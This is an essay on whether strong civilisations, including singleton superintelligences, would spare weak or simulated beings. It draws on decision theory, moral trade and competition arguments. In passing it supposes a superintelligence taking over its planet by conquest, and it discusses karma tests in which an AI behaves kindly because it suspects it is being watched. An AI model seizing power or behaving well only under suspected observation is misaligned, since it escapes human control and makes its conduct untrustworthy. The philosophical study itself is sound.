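Power can be unequal between civilisations as well as within them, and the two kinds of inequality don't always go together. A civilisation with a single ruler may be weaker than all its neighbours, and a federation of equals may be able to overpower everyone it meets.

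### Worlds with a single ruler

Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world in which one agent makes all the important decisions. This agent could be a government, a company or an AI system. If it rules over many subjects, it probably forbids them to steal from each other, because feuds and guards use up resources it could spend on its own projects. But it can take things from them without permission, and nobody can punish it for doing so. The ruler may therefore never learn to respect boundaries, even though its subjects learn not to take what it has given to others. This matters for civilisations beyond contact because the ruler decides how to treat them.

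A ruler that took power recently may still have habits from before it did. The directors of a company that took over the world would have spent most of their lives under ordinary law, among people who could sue them. Their habits from that time might last for a while, though nothing would reinforce them.

Self-interest can also restrain a ruler nobody can resist. The economist Mancur Olson compared roving bandits, who take everything they find, with a bandit who settles down and takes only a regular share so that the same farmers will have something next year. This motive gives a ruler no reason to spare people beyond the horizon, since they will never produce anything it can collect. A ruler that profits from simulated workers would have a self-interested reason to keep them productive, but not to keep them happy.

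Spreading power among many groups reduces the expected torment of simulated people only if the groups can influence each other's decisions. Suppose that anyone with power has a 10 per cent chance of deciding to torment such people. A single ruler then has a 90 per cent chance of leaving them alone. If 20 groups share power equally and decide independently, the chance that all of them leave simulated people alone is only 12 per cent. But each group has only a twentieth of the resources, so the expected amount of torment is the same in both cases.

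### Wei Dai's sub-agents

Wei Dai's objection about shutting down AI agents was partly about a singleton. He imagined a civilisation run the way he writes software, with countless agents that all share the goals of a central superintelligence. The superintelligence had taken over its planet by conquest, or through mergers that the other side accepted under threat of conquest. The agents might think stealing is good, because waiting for permission often wastes resources, or they might never think of it as a moral question.

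He concluded that the norm against stealing depends on two facts about people. First, they can't reliably pass their values on to others, so people want different things and have a motive to steal. Second, a thief's gains are limited because he can't create a loyal helper to make full use of what he takes.

Critch asked in reply how often Wei Dai intervenes per token, the small piece of text a language model produces at each step. If he redirects an agent after more than half of its tokens, Critch thinks it is strange to call it a separate agent and that the boundary should go around the larger system. If he rarely intervenes, Critch wanted to know why. Wei Dai answered that it is sometimes more efficient to start a new agent from a known good state than to rescue one that has gone wrong. With more advanced agents this might almost never happen, and then the civilisation might have little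 use for the concept of stealing.

Critch's reply preserves his definition but doesn't solve the problem for disconnected civilisations. If the boundary surrounds the whole civilisation, its internal transfers aren't theft, so it has had no practice at home in refraining from theft. If the sub-agents have their own boundaries, the centre may rarely intervene and still not respect them, just as an employer who seldom moves people to a different desk may still think all the desks belong to the firm.

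Another commenter asked how to tell a civilisation that has no use for stealing from one that thinks it wrong, and suggested looking at how each treats other civilisations. A singleton surrounded by equals would learn about theft from war and trade. One that has met nobody would have to decide how to treat people beyond its horizon without having experienced any norm between equals. Such civilisations may not be rare. Another commenter told Critch that, if he weights the cosmic population by the resources each member controls, he gives too little weight to singletons that have consumed their home planets.

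### Agreements about outsiders

Groups that share power can agree on restraint that none of them would show alone. Suppose ten equally powerful groups can each exploit one distant people, gaining the usual 1 while the victims lose 4. Every group cares slightly about such people and counts a twentieth of their losses as its own, so each theft is a loss of 0.2 for every group, whoever commits it.

Suppose ten groups each have one opportunity to steal. The thief gains 1 from each theft, but every group cares enough about the victims to lose 0.2 whenever any group steals. A group that stops on its own gives up 1 and is spared only 0.2, so it carries on. But if all ten steal, each gains 1 and loses 2, so all of them would prefer an enforceable ban. A single ruler with the same values and all ten opportunities would gain 10 and lose only 2, so it would keep stealing.

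Restraint here is a public good because everyone who wants it benefits, no matter who holds back. *Moral public goods are a big deal*, by the research group Forethought, looks at spending on goals that a whole society shares. Coordination and spread-out power increased this spending for most of the kinds of preference its researchers tested, though they are very uncertain what people will prefer in the long run. They also point out that a shared goal can be bad, such as sadism. If all ten groups slightly enjoyed the victims' losses, the same sort of agreement would produce more theft.

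Agreement is also possible when only a few people care. *Convergence and Compromise* (Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) discusses moral trade, in which people make exchanges because they want the world to be better. For example, if Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob might start recycling in return for Annie no longer dropping litter. Similarly, a minority who care about digital minds might pay an indifferent majority to treat them well. Suppose a theft gains one group 1 and the victim loses 4. A second group that counts half of the victim's loss would value preventing the theft at 2. It could pay the first group 1.5 not to steal, and both groups would be better off.

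People who care about distant civilisations can only bargain for their protection if they have something to offer. If each person in power has a 5 per cent chance of caring enough to give something up for that protection, the chance that at least one of them does is 5 per cent with a single ruler, but about 92 per cent with 50 people whose values are independent. For this reason, Forethought lists concentrated power as an obstacle to moral trade. Some people who read drafts of the Forethought essay thought that even a dictator would, under good conditions, work out what is best and do it. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt this, because people may reach different conclusions after reflection, or may not want to act on them.

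They also observe that past campaigns against discrimination succeeded partly because the victims could protest, strike and argue for themselves, whereas chickens can't. People beyond the horizon can't make their case to us either, so their protection depends on someone with power taking up their cause.

But anyone who takes up their cause also becomes easier to threaten. In an example from Forethought, Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob, who cares about them, gives her some of his resources. Somebody could also create simulated people just to threaten to harm them, and the more people who have the power to do this, the more likely it is that one of them will. Moorhouse and MacAskill think even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could destroy much of the future's value, if bad things count for more than good ones. They aren't sure that any legal system could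 reliably prevent such threats and still be stable and acceptable to everyone. Without one, spreading power out could leave simulated people worse off than a single indifferent ruler would.

### Strong and weak civilisations

In the comments on his essay *How does The Circle grow, exactly?*, Ray Arnold imagines two agents, Alice and Bob, who meet in the wilderness and want the same resources for different purposes. If Alice is vastly stronger, and neither has evolved empathy or universal altruism, he thinks it is almost inevitable that she will take what Bob has. If neither can tell who would win, he thinks they will negotiate, though the negotiation may take the form of a war. He expects aliens in the second situation to discover some of the same norms independently, such as keeping promises and not shooting messengers.

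Two civilisations beyond each other's horizons don't fit either description, since neither can reach the other's supplies. A simulator and the people it simulates fit the first one very well.

Arnold wrote the essay after singing an Irish song that mocks England's claim to have civilised Ireland. His morality forbids stealing, even from outsiders, but he thinks empires were built partly on theft and helped produce the morality he now condemns them by. If he went back in time and founded a humanist religion that forbade forcible expansion, he thinks expansionist religions would outcompete it. He also suspects that the self-serving claim to rule people for their own good was a necessary step towards caring about everyone. He says he isn't a historian, and he leaves the puzzle unresolved.

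If he is right, conquerors first robbed outsiders and then, over generations, absorbed them into a shared society where their complaints counted. No empire can absorb a civilisation beyond the horizon, so its people will never gain a voice this way. Simulated people might gain one if the simulator came to depend on them.

Arnold also considers letting the strong break a norm if they later compensate the people they harmed. He finds this hard to apply to empires, because the culprits may be dead and nobody knows which of their successors should compensate the victims. If a horizon separates the thief from its victims, the thief could at most do something in its own region that the victims would value.

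### Whether ruthless civilisations outgrow restrained ones

Arnold's point about expansionist religions may apply to whole civilisations. Critch considers the worry that civilisations with exploitative norms could expand by conquest and dominate the cosmic population. He accepts that invasions probably happen, but argues that they are cosmically Schelling-bad for much the same reason as theft. He thinks Earth should probably devote some resources to self-defence, though he doesn't know how much.

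This argument is about what civilisations would call good, and it doesn't show that conquerors will stay rare. Because he weights civilisations by population, successful conquerors would also have more influence on the cosmic answer.

In *Can goodness compete?*, a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two problems with competition. The first is that competitors may waste resources in a way they all regret, as in an arms race, where an agreement can help everybody. The second is that good values may themselves be a handicap. Some people assume they need not be, because an agent with good values can copy whatever strategy its rivals use to gain resources and behave differently only when spending them. Paul Christiano named this the strategy-stealing assumption.

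Carlsmith thinks it may well be false. His main example is a "locust-like" agent, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy for something wouldn't copy this, and it couldn't bargain with the locust either, because burning galaxies is what the locust wants. Refusing to lie or steal, or taking time to reflect, could put an agent at a similar disadvantage.

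Sparing people who can't respond puts a civilisation at a disadvantage only if exploiting them would produce growth. Suppose that forced simulated labour lets ruthless civilisations grow by 1 per cent more each century than restrained ones. If growth compounds and the two groups start out the same size, the ruthless ones will be twice as large after about 70 centuries and 99 times as large after about 460.

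But a civilisation that has filled its own region can grow only by moving outwards. If ruthless civilisations travel only 1 per cent faster than restrained ones, each will have reached a volume of space about 3 per cent larger, however long they travel. A restrained civilisation could survive that disadvantage if it can defend what it holds.

Nobody knows whether conflict in space favours defenders. A commenter on the talk put the chance that it does at perhaps 80 per cent, and so estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about this. He adds that competitiveness isn't a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

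He tentatively concludes that the best futures would need a good deal of control over such competition, such as a ban on creating locust-like agents. He finds this frightening, because the power to stop such agents could become oppressive or prevent all change. Such control would also concentrate power in much the way that makes norms between equals unnecessary. A world authority that kept the ruthless in check might protect restrained civilisations from their rivals but still see no reason to spare people who could never respond.

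Civilisations compete in this way only if they can reach each other. Those beyond our horizon cannot take our territory, even if all of them are ruthless, so their success gives us no competitive reason to copy them.

### Insurance against being weak

Strong civilisations may still have a reason for restraint. Critch's suggestion that sentient beings would want a norm of mercy, in case they become powerless, treats the norm as a kind of insurance. Suppose that a civilisation doesn't yet know which side of an act of exploitation it will be on, and thinks it has a chance q of being the strong party. If the rules allow exploitation, it expects to gain q·g and lose (1 − q)·h. It therefore prefers a ban when

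q·g < (1 − q)·h.

With g = 1 and h = 4, it wants the ban if q is less than 0.8. At q = 0.5, allowing exploitation would leave it 1.5 worse off on average. At q = 0.9, it would be 0.5 better off, so it would reject the ban.

If each exploiter has one victim, half of the parties are strong, so a civilisation that knows nothing else about itself should set q at 0.5. For q to reach 0.8, four exploiters would have to share each victim, each gaining 1 while the victim loses 4 in all. A cautious civilisation might want the ban even then. If it treats the loss of 4 as seriously as an ordinary loss of 12, it prefers the ban as long as q is below about 0.92.

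People buy insurance before they know whose house will burn down, and those whose houses survive can't demand their money back. But no court can hold a strong civilisation to a ban on exploitation that it would have wanted before it knew it was strong. Critch's argument explains why a strong civilisation would want others to be merciful, but if it later became weak, nobody beyond its horizon would know whether it had been merciful itself.

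Once a civilisation knows that it is strong, q no longer affects its ordinary calculations. A causal reasoner that doesn't care about the victims gains 1 by exploiting them. An evidential reasoner might regard its own restraint as evidence that other strong civilisations are restrained too, but their restraint doesn't help it if none of them could exploit it anyway. To keep to the ban as insurance, a strong civilisation has to choose updatelessly, acting on the policy it would have chosen before learning its position.

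### Paying after losing the toss

The standard example of updateless choice comes from *Counterfactual Mugging*, a forum post by Vladimir Nesov. Omega, an honest and perfectly reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking you for the $100.

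Paying now gains you nothing, but a policy of paying, chosen before the toss, would have been worth $4,950 on average, which is half of $10,000 minus half of $100. An updateless reasoner therefore pays. A strong civilisation is like someone who has seen how the coin landed, and sparing the weak is like handing over the $100.

Alexander (2018), in *The Hour I First Believed*, extends the idea to rich and poor. He imagines a poor person telling a rich one that God decided which of them would be rich. Before God decided, the poor person had resolved to give if rich, provided the other would have done the same. Alexander thinks people who would pay in Nesov's problem might agree to give here too. He compares the argument to Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose the rules of their society without knowing their own place in it.

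He then applies it to superintelligences in separate universes that merge their values into one shared goal. They could weight each member by its strength, but they might give weaker members extra weight, because each might have been one of the weak. In the invented theft, a merged goal forbids stealing only if the victim's weight is above a fifth. If the victim has 5 per cent of the power, weighting by strength therefore permits the theft, whereas equal weights forbid it. Alexander published the post on April Fools' Day and presents it all as speculation.

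### Objections to updateless restraint

Alexander mentions two difficulties that his argument passes over. The poor person may be unable to predict what the rich one would do, and may not have resolved anything before knowing who was poor. Civilisations face both problems. None of them existed before it had a position in the universe, so none could have made the agreement in advance.

Omega's role is also hard to fill. You can gain from being someone who pays because Omega bases its own payment on what you would do. If A had been weak and B strong, A's willingness to spare others would have helped it only if B had shown mercy for that reason, or because B reasoned in the same way. Let s be how much likelier B would have been to spare A if A's policy is to spare the weak. Before it knows its position, A should then choose that policy when

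(1 − q)·s·h > q·g.

| Chance q of being strong | Lowest s at which sparing the weak pays |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 1 (break-even) |
| 0.9 | None |

The threshold of 0.8 therefore holds only if the imagined B would have followed A's policy exactly. If B would have robbed A whatever A's policy was, s is zero and A gains no protection by refraining from theft.

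One can also imagine a predictor that rewards the opposite policy, giving $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. If you expect to meet one of the two predictors, a policy of paying Omega is better only if the chance of meeting the second is below about a third. Mercy towards the weak is likewise the better policy only if powerful civilisations are more likely to reward it than to reward ruthlessness. That seems plausible, since most agents would rather deal with the merciful, but it is a guess about civilisations nobody has observed.

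It is also unclear how much A should pretend not to know. If it ignores everything about itself, it might set q at 0.5 and accept the ban. If it remembers that it evolved early, on a planet rich in resources, it might set q at 0.95 and reject the ban. A strong civilisation that wants to exploit people could choose whichever starting point suits it. Defenders of the argument need a reason to prefer one starting point, but such a reason, like fairness to the weak, might support the ban without appealing to insurance.

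Somebody who rejects updateless choice will say that paying after the toss is simply a loss. Parfit made much the same objection to Gauthier. Supporters can reply that agents who would pay do better on average across both results of the toss, but a civilisation that knows it is strong already knows which result it got.

### Civilisations that may be wrong about their strength

A civilisation that isn't sure it is strong may have a more ordinary reason for caution. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* proposes that humans simulate powerful agents and give more resources to those that treat weaker agents kindly. An AI system that knew of such tests might suspect that it was in one. The testers would punish harsh agents only mildly, because the testers might be in a test themselves. An agent that could gain 1 by exploiting others, or 100 by being kind in a test, should refrain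 from exploitation if it thinks the chance that it is being tested is above 1 per cent. But this reason applies only if there may be observers who can respond, and those observers might reward ruthlessness instead.

A civilisation can be strong in one relationship and weak in another. For example, it may simulate people while living in somebody else's simulation. Suppose that simulations are nested in a chain, that exploitation gains a simulator 1 and takes 4 from those it simulates, and that every civilisation makes the same choice about whether to exploit. If they all do, a civilisation in the middle of the chain loses 3 overall, while the one at the top gains 1.

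Let u be the chance that A is at the top. By evidential reasoning, A should refrain when 4(1 − u) > 1, or u < 0.75. A may actually be in the weak position now, so it doesn't have to imagine that it might have been somebody else. If its choice is only weakly linked to its simulator's, A must be much less confident of being at the top for restraint to be worthwhile. If the link is below a quarter, restraint isn't worthwhile even for a civilisation certain that it is being simulated.
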